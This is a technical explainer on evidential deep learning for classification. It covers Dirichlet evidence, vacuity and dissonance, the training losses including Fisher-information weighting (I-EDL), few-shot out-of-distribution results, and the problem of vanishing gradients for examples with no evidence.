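An ordinary classifier ends with softmax, which exponentiates each raw output and divides by the sum of the exponentials. In a 5-way task, the outputs (2, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (5, 3, 3, 3, 3) both give the leading class a probability of 0.65, because adding the same number to every output cancels in the division. Softmax therefore discards the overall level of the outputs, which evidential deep learning keeps and uses to measure uncertainty.

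### From outputs to probabilities

The last layer still produces one number per class. Instead of softmax, Sensoy and colleagues apply ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The resulting numbers $e_1, \dots, e_N$ are the evidence for each class. The rest is arithmetic:

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \alpha_k, \qquad \hat p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{N}{S}$$

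Here $\hat p_k$ is the predicted probability of class k, S is the Dirichlet strength and u is the vacuity. With evidence (4, 0, 0, 0, 0), the parameters α are (5, 1, 1, 1, 1) and S is 9. The predicted probability of the first class and the vacuity are both 5/9, or about 0.56.

The parameters α define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Its density at a set of probabilities p is proportional to

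$$\prod_{k=1}^{N} p_k^{\alpha_k - 1}$$

When every α is 1, all sets of probabilities are equally plausible. Raising one class's α moves the distribution towards sets in which that class is likely. The mean of the distribution is $\hat p$, and the variance of $p_k$ is $\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)/(S+1)$, so a larger S means a narrower distribution.

The formula comes from counting. Suppose an urn holds balls of five colours in unknown proportions, and all proportions are equally plausible at first. If someone draws four balls, returning each to the urn, and all four are red, Bayes' rule gives a Dirichlet distribution over the proportions with parameters (5, 1, 1, 1, 1). An evidential classifier does the same calculation with a network's outputs in place of the counts.

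Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* that most recent work replaces ReLU with the exponential function or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. The choice of activation changes the scale of the evidence. For the raw outputs (2, 0, 0, 0, 0), vacuity is 0.71 with ReLU, 0.51 with softplus and 0.31 with the exponential. Training adapts the outputs to the activation, but a vacuity of 0.5 may still not mean the same thing in two differently built classifiers.

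With the exponential, only the added 1 makes the prediction differ from softmax. Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, point out that setting α equal to the exponentiated outputs gives exactly the softmax probabilities. N/S is then no longer a proper vacuity because it can exceed one. For example, it is 2.7 if all five outputs are −1.

### Belief and conflict

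The added 1 comes from subjective logic, a formalism for reasoning with uncertain opinions. Subjective logic builds on Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets a person assign belief to a whole set of possibilities without dividing it among them. Belief assigned to the set of all classes means "I don't know". Subjective logic adds a rule for turning that undivided belief into probabilities. In the general form that Jøsang, Cho and Chen (2018), in *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions*, use,

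$$\alpha_k = e_k + W a_k, \qquad \hat p_k = b_k + a_k u, \qquad b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{W}{S}$$

The base rate $a_k$ is the probability of class k before any evidence, the prior weight W is the number of observations the base rates count as, and $b_k$ is the belief in class k. The beliefs and u add up to one. Setting W = N and every base rate to 1/N recovers α = e + 1 and u = N/S. With evidence (4, 0, 0, 0, 0), the belief in the first class is 4/9, and the undivided part, u, is 5/9. Each class receives a fifth of u, so the probability of the first class is 5/9.

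Vacuity measures how little evidence there is, but it doesn't depend on whether the evidence agrees. Jøsang and colleagues measure conflict with dissonance:

$$\text{diss} = \sum_k b_k \,\frac{\sum_{j \neq k} \beta_{jk}\, b_j}{1 - u - b_k}, \qquad \beta_{jk} = \frac{2\min(b_j, b_k)}{b_j + b_k}$$

The balance $\beta_{jk}$ of two beliefs is 1 when they are equal and 0 when one of them is zero, and $1 - u - b_k$ is the total belief in the classes other than k. Dissonance multiplies the belief in each class by its average balance with the other beliefs, weighted by their size, and sums the results. When only one class has evidence, the average for that class becomes 0/0. Jøsang and colleagues set such fractions to 1, which would give (40, 0, 0, 0, 0) a dissonance of 0.89 although no evidence conflicts. The sensible value is 0, the limit as the other classes' evidence approaches 0. This also fits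 the convention in *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (2022), which sets the balance to 0 whenever either belief is 0. *Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data* (2020) also sets dissonance to 0 when no class has evidence.

### Six queries in a 5-way task

| Evidence | Strength | Highest probability | Vacuity | Dissonance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
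| (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 5 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0 |
| (4, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 9 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
| (40, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 45 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0 |
| (30, 10, 0, 0, 0) | 45 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| (20, 20, 0, 0, 0) | 45 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| (8, 8, 8, 8, 8) | 45 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.89 |

The queries with evidence (4, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (20, 20, 0, 0, 0) both get middling confidence, the first because it has little evidence, all for one class, and the second because its plentiful evidence is split evenly between two classes. Confidence alone can't distinguish these cases. For example, evidence of (2.5, 0, 0, 0, 0) gives a top probability of 0.47, the same as (20, 20, 0, 0, 0), but its vacuity is 0.67 instead of 0.11. If vacuity and dissonance mean what their names suggest, the user should look for more examples when vacuity is high and accept that the image is ambiguous when dissonance is high.

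The extra information disappears when all the evidence is for one class. Confidence is then

$$\hat p = 1 - \frac{N-1}{N}\,u$$

so for a fixed number of classes, ranking queries by vacuity gives the same order as ranking them by confidence. Vacuity can improve OOD detection over confidence only if the network gives evidence to more than one class on at least some queries.

### What the training loss rewards

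For one training example, let $y_k$ be 1 for the labelled class and 0 for all the others. This is called a one-hot label. Sensoy and colleagues take the squared distance between the label and a set of probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet distribution, and compute its expected value. That splits into a prediction error, which is the squared error of the mean, and a variance. They then add a penalty:

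$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_k (y_k - \hat p_k)^2 + \sum_k \frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{S+1} + \lambda_t\, \text{KL}\big[\text{Dir}(\tilde\alpha)\,\|\,\text{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big]$$

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The parameters $\tilde\alpha$ equal α except that the labelled class is reset to 1. The penalty therefore compares the evidence for the wrong classes with no evidence at all. If the label is the first class, the terms have these values:

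| Evidence | Squared error | Variance | KL penalty at λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.800 | 0.133 | 0 |
| (4, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.247 | 0.064 | 0 |
| (40, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0 |
| (20, 20, 0, 0, 0) | 0.504 | 0.012 | 5.71 |
| (0, 40, 0, 0, 0) | 1.788 | 0.004 | 8.05 |

The squared error falls when the labelled class gets a higher probability. Because 1 is added to each class's evidence, a high probability requires a lot of evidence. In a 5-way task, a probability of 0.99 requires 395 units for the right class and none for the others. Sensoy and colleagues also tried two losses based on the logarithm of the probability, but these produced excessively high beliefs and less stable results.

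The variance term falls as the total evidence grows, even if the evidence is no more decisive. Doubling the evidence in a tie, from (20, 20, 0, 0, 0) to (40, 40, 0, 0, 0), leaves the squared error almost unchanged, at 0.501, but halves the variance to 0.006. In *R-EDL*, Chen, Gao and Xu (2024) drop the term because they argue that it keeps pushing the evidence up throughout training and so makes over-confidence worse. Its direct contribution is small, though. Sensoy and colleagues prove that it is always smaller than the squared error.

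The loss includes a KL penalty because its other two terms can leave misleading evidence in place. Sensoy and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to treat a large circle as evidence for the digit zero, although some sixes contain the same circle. If the training data has few such sixes, reducing the evidence from circles would raise the loss on zeros more than it lowers the loss on sixes, so the network keeps producing evidence for zero on those sixes. The penalty increases the loss from that evidence. Sensoy and colleagues want the total evidence to shrink to zero for an example that the network can't classify correctly.

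If the penalty had full weight from the start, it could push the network towards zero evidence on examples it would later learn to classify. Its weight therefore rises gradually, as $\lambda_t = \min(1, t/10)$, where t is the number of passes through the training data. *probly* (2026) uses other schedules, raising the weight to 1 over 100 passes for CIFAR-10, but only to 0.01 over 5 passes for the much larger ImageNet dataset.

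Evidence for the labelled class carries no penalty. Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* that the network can therefore lower its loss just by enlarging its features and weights, which also produces high evidence for random noise. Their version penalises evidence for every class and limits how much the last layer can output. Hayta and colleagues cite two other groups who argue for dropping the penalty altogether to improve OOD detection.

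In the original experiments, the full loss produced more cautious predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Sensoy and colleagues gradually rotated an image of the digit 1. An ordinary network classified it as a 2 with high probability between about 60 and 100 degrees, while the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees. They also trained networks on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested them on the other five. The evidential network was the most uncertain of the methods compared on the unseen classes, and its accuracy on the classes it was trained on was 83%, against 76% for the ordinary network. But these networks had thousands of training images per class, and the comparison measured uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is higher when they are more evenly spread. The comparison shows that the probabilities were more evenly spread on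 unfamiliar inputs, but it does not test whether vacuity adds anything to them.

Later results suggest that vacuity adds little on such data. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Fisher Information-based Evidential Deep Learning*, trained standard evidential networks on CIFAR-10 and scored inputs by confidence and by Dirichlet strength, which gives the same ranking as vacuity. AUPR was 78.9 for confidence and 79.1 for strength with house numbers as the OOD inputs, and 84.3 and 84.2 with CIFAR-100 images. The scores should be this close if the loss had removed most of the evidence for the wrong classes, because confidence and strength would then rank inputs the same way.

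### A dog and a cat in one picture

Removing that evidence is harmful when a "wrong" class is a reasonable answer. Deng and colleagues describe an image that contains both a dog and a cat. A good classifier should find evidence for both, but a one-hot label can mark only one. If the label is "dog", evidence of 20 for each animal gives a loss of 6.22 at λ = 1, and almost all of that loss comes from the KL penalty. Removing the evidence for "cat" lowers the loss to 0.04. They argue that standard training over-penalises such evidence and so underestimates the ambiguity in the data. To address this, they weight the loss with Fisher information.

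The problem remains even if the labels are fair. Suppose half of all such images have the label "dog" and half have "cat", and the network gives the two classes equal evidence e and the other three none. One can then find the e with the lowest average loss:

| Final weight λ | Best evidence per animal | Vacuity | Dissonance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 13.5 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
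| 0 | no upper limit | approaches 0 | approaches 1 |

At full weight, the network appears to have almost no evidence about the images, although it may have trained on thousands. At the weight *probly* uses for ImageNet, the same images show strong conflict. A real network can't choose its evidence separately for each image, so these values are only tendencies. Still, they show that the split between ignorance and conflict, the reason for having two measures, depends heavily on a training setting.

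### Evidence is not a count of examples

In a few-shot task, the evidence usually comes from a small layer on top of frozen features. Deng and colleagues, for example, train a one-layer classifier on the features of the support set. If evidence were a count of support examples, no class in a 5-way 1-shot task could have more than 1 unit, and even a perfect match would get a probability of only 2/6 (0.33) and a vacuity of 0.83. A layer trained on the same five images can output 40 units. The loss keeps falling as evidence for the labelled class rises, from 0.31 at 4 units to 0.01 at 40, so the final amount of evidence depends partly on the length of training and the step size.

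Gao and colleagues interpret $e_k$ as a number of observations of class k, and suggest that "observation" might be a clearer word than "evidence". Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, call the outputs pseudo-counts, which is more accurate. They analyse a version of the loss that uses the logarithm of the probability and applies the KL penalty to all classes. There, the ideal output for a single labelled example is 1/λ units of evidence for its class, so each label counts as one observation when the weight λ is 1 and as a hundred when it is 0.01.

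*A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* describes a different design, in which evidence represents the number of training examples of each class near the input. This count is necessarily low for an input far from all the training data, but a learned linear layer can assign such an input high evidence. In the earlier example of two classes on a line, suppose training produces an output of 4 times the feature value for the second class and −4 times the feature value for the first. With ReLU, a query at +1 gets 4 units of evidence for the second class and a vacuity of 0.33. A query at +10, far from both classes, gets 40 units and a lower vacuity of 0.05. Researchers also disagree about whether low evidence can ever show that a model lacks knowledge.

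### Where weights can enter

Weights in the loss, such as the weight λ on the KL penalty, change what the network learns to output. Fisher-information weighting changes how much the error on each class counts, depending on how much evidence the class already has. Another method, which Liu and colleagues call RED, rewards evidence for the correct class and gives that reward more weight when vacuity is high.

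The prior weight W and the base rates affect how evidence becomes a probability. Chen and colleagues note that subjective logic does not require W to equal the number of classes, N. With equal base rates, evidence (4, 0, 0, 0, 0) gives the first class a probability of 0.84 when W = 1, compared with 0.56 when W = N = 5. Unequal base rates move the prediction towards the classes that were more likely beforehand, most strongly when there is little evidence.

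A classifier can also weight evidence when several examples each supply some about the same query. Suppose each of five support images of a finch contributes 8 units of evidence. Adding them gives 40 units and a probability of 0.91, while averaging them gives 8 units and 0.69. Adding makes sense if the images are independent, and averaging makes sense if they are nearly identical frames of the same bird. *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* (2018) covers both rules, along with a weighted one that gives more influence to sources with less uncertainty. In *Categories of Belief Fusion*, Jøsang (2018) argues that no single rule suits every situation, so the choice requires knowing how the sources relate to each other.

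## What changes when the training loss is weighted by Fisher information?

Deng and colleagues designed Fisher-information weighting for ambiguous images, such as one showing both a dog and a cat. Their method, I-EDL, penalizes an error much less when the class already has a lot of evidence than when it has none. In their few-shot tests, the weighting raised the AUPR for OOD detection by 4 to 9 points. It is much less clear whether it also makes the classifier's confidence more reliable.

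### A weight for each class

Fisher information measures how much an observation reveals about an unknown parameter. Here the observation is a set of class probabilities p drawn from the Dirichlet distribution, and the unknown parameters are α. If ℓ is the logarithm of the Dirichlet density, the Fisher information matrix is

$$\mathcal{I}(\alpha) = E\left[\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \alpha}\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \alpha^T}\right] = \text{diag}\big(\psi'(\alpha_1), \dots, \psi'(\alpha_N)\big) - \psi'(S)\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T$$

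where $\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T$ is a matrix filled with ones and ψ′ is the trigamma function:

$$\psi'(x) = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \frac{1}{(x+i)^2}$$

The trigamma function falls as x grows, roughly like 1/x. Since α is the evidence plus one, each class gets these values:

| Evidence for the class | ψ′(α) |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.645 |
| 1 | 0.645 |
| 4 | 0.221 |
| 10 | 0.095 |
| 40 | 0.025 |

The Fisher information for a class with no evidence is 17 times that for a class with ten units of evidence. The first unit changes the shape of the distribution a great deal, but the effect shrinks with each added unit and is very small by the forty-first.

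To turn this into a loss, Deng and colleagues use the fact that minimising squared error amounts to assuming Gaussian noise. The standard evidential loss treats the label as a set of probabilities plus noise of equal variance on every class. They replace the equal variances with the covariance matrix $\sigma^2\,\mathcal{I}(\alpha)^{-1}$, which assumes noisier labels for classes with more evidence. The loss then treats a label that contradicts strong evidence as probably due to noise, so that label changes the network's output less during training.

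The negative logarithm of this Gaussian density has two parts that depend on α. One is the squared error weighted by the Fisher matrix. The other comes from the constant that makes the density integrate to one, and contains the logarithm of the matrix's determinant. The term with ψ′(S) drops out of the weighted error, because the label and the probabilities both sum to one and their differences therefore sum to zero. Only the trigamma weights remain. With the KL penalty from the standard loss added back, the loss for one example is

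$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_k \psi'(\alpha_k)\left[(y_k - \hat p_k)^2 + \frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{S+1}\right] - \lambda_I \log|\mathcal{I}(\alpha)| + \lambda_t\,\text{KL}\big[\text{Dir}(\tilde\alpha)\,\|\,\text{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big]$$

with

$$\log|\mathcal{I}(\alpha)| = \sum_k \log \psi'(\alpha_k) + \log\left(1 - \sum_k \frac{\psi'(S)}{\psi'(\alpha_k)}\right)$$

In the derivation, $\lambda_I$ equals σ², the assumed noise in the labels. In practice, Deng and colleagues choose $\lambda_I$ by trying several values on validation classes. Setting every trigamma weight to 1 and $\lambda_I$ to 0 recovers the standard loss.

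The weighted error needs an additional penalty because a network can lower the weights by adding evidence. If a network gives all five classes 40 units each, it has learned nothing about the image. Its ordinary squared error is 0.8, the same as with no evidence, but its weighted squared error falls from 1.32 to 0.02. The log-determinant term penalizes this solution. Before multiplication by $\lambda_I$, the term is −1.4 with no evidence, 5.1 with 40 units for one class and 23.1 with 40 units for every class. At the small values of $\lambda_I$ that the researchers used, however, the KL penalty provides most of the protection, adding 7.1 to the loss of the uninformative solution at full weight.

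Deng and colleagues justify the KL term with a PAC-Bayesian bound, which limits how much worse a trained predictor can do on new data than on its training data. The bound applies to probability distributions over a network's parameters, but they use it for Dirichlet distributions over class probabilities, so it motivates the term without guaranteeing anything about the trained classifier. They also simplify the result until it matches the penalty that Sensoy and colleagues already used.

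### How much evidence for the cat survives?

Suppose the label is "dog" and the network has 20 units of evidence for the dog. Giving the cat 20 units as well raises the loss by these amounts, with $\lambda_I$ at 0.01, the value chosen for five of the eight few-shot settings:

| Term | Standard loss | I-EDL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error and variance | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Log-determinant | none | 0.04 |
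| KL penalty at full weight | 5.71 | 5.71 |

The trigamma weights almost eliminate the loss in the first row, which is the loss Deng and colleagues address in their argument about noise. But the KL penalty is much larger, and I-EDL leaves it unchanged. The weight on the penalty rises steadily and reaches 1 only on the last pass through the training data, so evidence for the cat adds little to the loss early in training and much more later.

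The earlier calculation for images that carry the label "dog" half the time and "cat" the other half shows how much this matters. The average loss is lowest at these values, with those for the standard loss repeated for comparison:

| Final KL weight | Evidence per animal, standard | Vacuity, standard | Evidence per animal, I-EDL | Vacuity, I-EDL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.9 | 0.74 |
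| 0.01 | 13.5 | 0.16 | 13 | 0.16 |
| 0 | no upper limit | approaches 0 | 23 | 0.10 |

At full KL weight, the Fisher terms quadruple the evidence for each animal, but most of the output still indicates ignorance rather than conflict. Lowering the weight on the KL penalty has a far larger effect than switching to I-EDL. With no KL penalty, the log-determinant keeps the evidence from growing without limit. The weighting therefore preserves some evidence for a plausible second class, but far less than the trigamma values alone would imply.

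### Bird photographs as foreign inputs

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran their few-shot test on *mini*-ImageNet, with 64 classes for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing. They used a frozen WideResNet-28-10, a deep image network, as the backbone. Their published code downloads the network's precomputed features, so each episode trains only a single layer, followed by softplus. They ran 10,000 episodes on the test classes for each setting.

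The OOD inputs come from CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird. Each episode has as many bird photographs as known queries, and the OOD score is the Dirichlet strength S. Known queries are the positive class when computing AUPR. The birds differ from the known queries in both class and source, so a detector might succeed partly by recognising that the photographs come from a different collection.

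Each cell gives the result for the standard evidential loss, then for I-EDL:

| Task | Accuracy (%) | Confidence AUPR | OOD AUPR | OOD AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5-way 1-shot | 61.00 → 63.82 | 80.59 → 82.00 | 65.40 → 74.76 | 59.72 → 70.08 |
| 5-way 5-shot | 80.38 → 82.00 | 93.92 → 94.09 | 76.53 → 82.48 | 72.01 → 79.81 |
| 5-way 20-shot | 85.54 → 88.12 | 97.51 → 97.54 | 79.78 → 85.40 | 76.16 → 83.38 |
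| 10-way 1-shot | 44.55 → 49.37 | 65.97 → 68.29 | 67.83 → 71.95 | 63.02 → 69.29 |
| 10-way 5-shot | 62.52 → 67.89 | 86.81 → 87.45 | 76.34 → 82.29 | 73.23 → 80.29 |
| 10-way 20-shot | 69.29 → 78.60 | 94.21 → 94.40 | 76.88 → 82.52 | 74.08 → 80.74 |

Confidence AUPR measures how well the largest Dirichlet parameter ranks correct answers above mistakes. I-EDL scores better in every cell, and Deng and colleagues found the same pattern on *tiered*-ImageNet, a larger benchmark with 608 classes. With 50 examples per class, the gain in OOD AUROC shrinks to 4.4 points in 5-way tasks and 3.4 in 10-way tasks.

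An ablation on the 5-way 5-shot task separates the two new terms. The KL penalty is present in every row:

| Loss | Accuracy (%) | Confidence AUPR | OOD AUPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 80.38 | 93.92 | 76.53 |
| Log-determinant added | 81.82 | 93.97 | 79.68 |
| Trigamma weights added | 81.27 | 94.42 | 81.75 |
| Both added | 82.00 | 94.09 | 82.48 |

The trigamma weights alone account for 5.2 of the 5.95 points of OOD improvement. Adding the log-determinant gains another 0.7 points but lowers the confidence AUPR. Accuracy was best with $\lambda_I$ near 0.001 and OOD detection with $\lambda_I$ near 0.01, so the researchers chose compromise values.

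### What chance and accuracy explain

According to the paper, each class in an episode has min(15, K) queries, so a 5-way 1-shot episode would have five queries from known classes and five bird images. The published margins of error imply that AUPR is averaged over episodes, in which case random scores would get 61% and the standard loss, at 65.40%, would be only about 4 points better.

However, the published margins are too small for five queries per episode. Over 10,000 episodes of that size, chance alone would give the accuracy a 95% margin of about 0.43 points. The published margin is 0.22, about what 75 queries per episode would produce. The 5-shot margins are also slightly too small for the stated 25 queries. This suggests that the experiments used 15 queries per class throughout, which would put the chance level at about 0.52 in all the 5-way tasks.

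The size of the improvement does not depend much on which query count is right. I-EDL moves from 12% to 36% of the distance between chance and a perfect AUPR with five queries per episode, and from 29% to 48% with 75. AUROC, whose chance level is 50 for any query count, rises by 10.4 points. The few-shot gain in OOD detection is therefore real on this pair of datasets, although an AUROC of 70 means that a random bird is still scored as more familiar than a random known query 30% of the time.

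The margins of error also show how much AUROC varies between tasks. In 5-way 5-shot episodes, the standard loss's margin of 0.33 points implies a standard deviation of about 17 points between episodes, compared with about 11 for I-EDL. Someone with a single task benefits from this lower variation as well as from I-EDL's higher average.

The chance level for confidence AUPR is roughly the classifier's accuracy, so it is higher for I-EDL, which is more accurate. In the 10-way 20-shot task, accuracy rises by 9.3 points but confidence AUPR by only 0.2. The scores can be corrected for chance by calculating how much of the distance from accuracy to a perfect score each classifier covers. This share is 81% for the standard classifier and 74% for I-EDL. In the 5-way 1-shot task both cover 50%, and in the other four settings I-EDL's share is between 1 and 4 points lower. The correction does not cause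 this decline, because the share would rise with accuracy for a fixed ROC curve. The more accurate classifier may have removed the mistakes that were easiest to spot, but these results provide no evidence that I-EDL is better at recognising its own errors.

The choice of score affects that conclusion somewhat. In *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*, Chen, Gao and Xu (2024) report results for both methods on the same few-shot protocol, with nearly identical accuracies but different confidence AUPRs. The AUPRs probably differ because they ranked the answers by a different score. In their results, the corrected share rises in three of the six tasks, including both 1-shot tasks, and falls in the other three. I-EDL may help a classifier rank its mistakes when examples are very scarce, but there is no consistent gain.

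Most of the OOD improvement is available to a user who looks only at the highest probability, so it does not come mainly from the amount of evidence. If it did, Dirichlet strength should detect birds much better than ordinary confidence does. For I-EDL, the AUROC of the two scores differs by 2.6 points in the 5-way 1-shot task and by 0.4 to 1.4 points in every other setting, including those with 50 examples per class.

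A comparison with label smoothing raises the question of what the Fisher weights contribute when K is 1. Label smoothing is a simple change to ordinary training that replaces the target of 1 for the labelled class with something slightly lower and spreads the remainder over the other classes. Deng and colleagues tested it on the 5-way tasks. The scores here are entropy for label smoothing and Dirichlet strength for the evidential methods:

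| Examples per class | Standard evidential loss | Label smoothing | I-EDL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 65.40 | 73.00 | 74.79 |
| 5 | 76.53 | 77.11 | 82.49 |
| 20 | 79.78 | 75.35 | 85.42 |

With one example per class, label smoothing achieves four fifths of I-EDL's gain in OOD AUPR. If both methods use the highest probability as the score, they perform about equally, with 72.03 for label smoothing and 71.95 for I-EDL. This makes sense because five support images with one label each contain no conflicting labels from which a network could learn that an image is ambiguous. The dog-and-cat argument therefore barely applies, and a likelier explanation is that both methods keep the last layer from overfitting the five images. Label smoothing cannot explain the results with more examples, where it falls well behind I-EDL and eventually behind the standard loss.

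### Later tests

Chen and colleagues' few-shot results match the original accuracies and strength-based OOD scores to within 0.06 points. Such close agreement suggests that they reran the same code or something close to it, so it confirms the numbers but doesn't test the method under new conditions. Under the same protocol, their own variant, R-EDL, does about as well as I-EDL or slightly better without any Fisher terms.

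Chen and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 are more independent, and I-EDL's advantage disappears in them. Deng and colleagues had reported accuracies of 83.55% for the standard loss and 89.20% for I-EDL. When Chen and colleagues trained both under the same settings, the accuracies were 88.48% and 88.38%. I-EDL was better at detecting house numbers, with an AUPR of 84.97 against 82.32, but worse on CIFAR-100 images. Its average AUPR over six OOD datasets was 82.01, against 82.32 for the standard loss. A weak baseline probably explains much of the original accuracy gain on CIFAR-10. It could also explain part of the 9-point gain in the 10-way 20-shot task, where the standard loss gets only 69% of queries right despite having 200 labelled images.

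Tang and colleagues found a large difference in favour of I-EDL on medical images. Its accuracy was 89.65%, compared with 82.72% for the standard loss, and its mean AUROC over three OOD collections was 50.77, compared with 29.88. But an AUROC of 50.77 is about chance level. The model trained with the standard loss had ranked OOD images as more familiar than known ones, and I-EDL only removed that error.

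The newer *GEM-FI* (Mohammed, Daneshfar and Liò, 2026) uses Fisher information to weight a network's output layers instead of applying trigamma weights to the classes. The network has three evidential output layers, called heads, and a router that sets how much each head contributes to a prediction. Training measures each head's sensitivity as the squared gradient of its log-probability with respect to its raw outputs, then shifts weight towards the less sensitive heads. The full system also learns an energy score that reduces confidence on unfamiliar inputs, and trains on synthetic outliers.

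The ablation by Mohammed and colleagues gives little support to the Fisher terms by themselves. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and house numbers as OOD inputs, the three-headed network had an AUPR of 90.60 before they added any Fisher terms. Penalising sensitive heads lowered it to 87.78, and also adding the shift in router weights lowered it to 75.01. It rose to 94.93 only after they switched on the energy training, and the complete system ended at 92.59. Mohammed and colleagues argue that the Fisher terms refine the routing once the energy score has become informative. In their sensitivity test, cutting the Fisher weight to a tenth of its default lowered the complete system's score by 1.2 points, which is consistent with a small benefit of that kind.

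They tested only on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, so GEM-FI does not repeat the few-shot experiment. It does include something missing from the I-EDL paper and its appendix, which is a comparison of ECE:

| Method on CIFAR-10 | ECE |
| --- | --- |
| Temperature scaling | 1.06 |
| GEM-FI | 2.42 |
| Standard evidential loss | 11.56 |
| I-EDL | 44.35 |

An ECE of 44 is very high for a classifier with about 88% accuracy. Over-confidence could account for at most 12 of those points, so the classifier must be severely under-confident.

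The exact value may be unreliable. Mohammed and colleagues report a Brier score of 59.73 for I-EDL in this comparison but 35.20 in another table of the same paper. They label the OOD column next to the ECE values as mean AUROC over two datasets, but its entries for the standard loss and I-EDL match Chen and colleagues' mean AUPRs over six datasets, including the margins of error. At least some of the baseline results therefore seem to be mislabelled results from another group's experiments.

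However, the error is in the direction that the I-EDL loss should produce. The standard loss always falls as evidence for the right class grows, but the log-determinant term makes the I-EDL loss rise again past a certain point. On CIFAR-10, Deng and colleagues used $\lambda_I = 0.05$. With that value and ten classes, the loss on a clear image is lowest at about 15 units of evidence for the right class and none for the others, which gives a confidence of only 0.64. A network that fitted every training image perfectly would still have a confidence far below its accuracy.

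For the 5-way 1-shot episodes, where $\lambda_I$ was 0.01, the same calculation gives an ideal confidence of 0.89 on a support image. This might even help, since accuracy on the queries is only 64%. For the 5-way 5-shot episodes, where $\lambda_I$ was 0.05, the ideal falls to 0.75, below I-EDL's 82% accuracy on the queries. A linear layer can give some queries more evidence than any support image, so the ideal isn't a strict limit on query confidence. Still, the setting that gave I-EDL its good OOD results at five shots probably made it under-confident on the known classes, an error that accuracy, AUPR and AUROC don't measure.

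## What happens to training examples for which the network finds no evidence?

Fisher-information weighting reduces the error on classes that already have plenty of evidence. But examples for which the network outputs almost no evidence for any class can stop contributing to training altogether. Pandey and Yu (2023), in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, traced this problem to the activation, the function that turns raw outputs into evidence. The problem matters for few-shot classification because every image of a new class is unfamiliar at first, and an evidential network is meant to output little evidence for unfamiliar images.

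### Where the gradient vanishes

Let o be the raw output for a class and A the activation, so that e = A(o) and α = e + 1. The calculation is simplest with the logarithmic version of the evidential loss, log S − log α for the labelled class. Its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that class's raw output, is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o} = \left(\frac{1}{S} - \frac{1}{\alpha}\right)A'(o)$$

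where A′ is the slope of the activation. Training moves each output against its gradient, so a negative value raises the output. In a 5-way task with no evidence, the bracket is 1/5 − 1 = −0.8, which is a strong push in the right direction. But the slope multiplies it. For a negative output, ReLU has a slope of zero. The slope of softplus is 1/(1 + exp(−o)) and that of the exponential is exp(o), and both approach zero as the output falls.

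If all five raw outputs have the same value, the gradient for the labelled class is:

| Raw outputs | ReLU | Softplus | Exponential | Ordinary softmax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0 | −0.164 | −0.215 | −0.8 |
| −3 | 0 | −0.036 | −0.038 | −0.8 |
| −5 | 0 | −0.0053 | −0.0054 | −0.8 |
| −10 | 0 | −0.00004 | −0.00004 | −0.8 |

Softmax avoids the problem because it is the exponential case without the added 1. When α equals the evidence e, the factor 1/α grows as fast as the slope shrinks, so the gradient is the predicted probability minus one. The added 1 that makes vacuity meaningful therefore also stops the network from learning from these examples.

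Pandey and Yu prove that the exponential gives larger updates than softplus when all outputs are negative, and they recommend it for that reason. However, the ratio of the two slopes at output o is 1 + exp(o), which falls from 2 at an output of 0 to 1.007 at −5, so the advantage almost disappears where it is needed most. The exponential is much better at correcting strong evidence for a wrong class. If a wrong class has 100 units of evidence in a 5-way task and the other classes have none, the gradient that lowers its output is 0.95 with the exponential and 0.01 with the other two activations.

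The KL penalty doesn't help an example with no evidence, because it only lowers evidence for the wrong classes. Updates from other examples may still help, since they change the same weights. Pandey and Yu showed that these updates can fail to help even on a trivial problem. They trained a small ReLU network on four images of handwritten digits, using the squared-error evidential loss without a KL penalty. The network soon found no evidence for two of the images, and training accuracy stayed at 50% through 100 iterations. The same network with softmax learned to classify all four.

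### Few labels and many classes

A dataset with 500 images per class can lose some of them without much harm, because similar images remain. In a 5-way 1-shot task, losing one image leaves a class with no examples, and getting every query from that class wrong lowers accuracy by 20 points.

An example with no evidence is also less likely to recover when it is the only one in its class. When a single layer is trained on frozen features, examples of a class push that class's output up, and examples of other classes push it down. With five examples per class, the other four can still raise the output if one is lost, but with one example per class there are no others to raise it.

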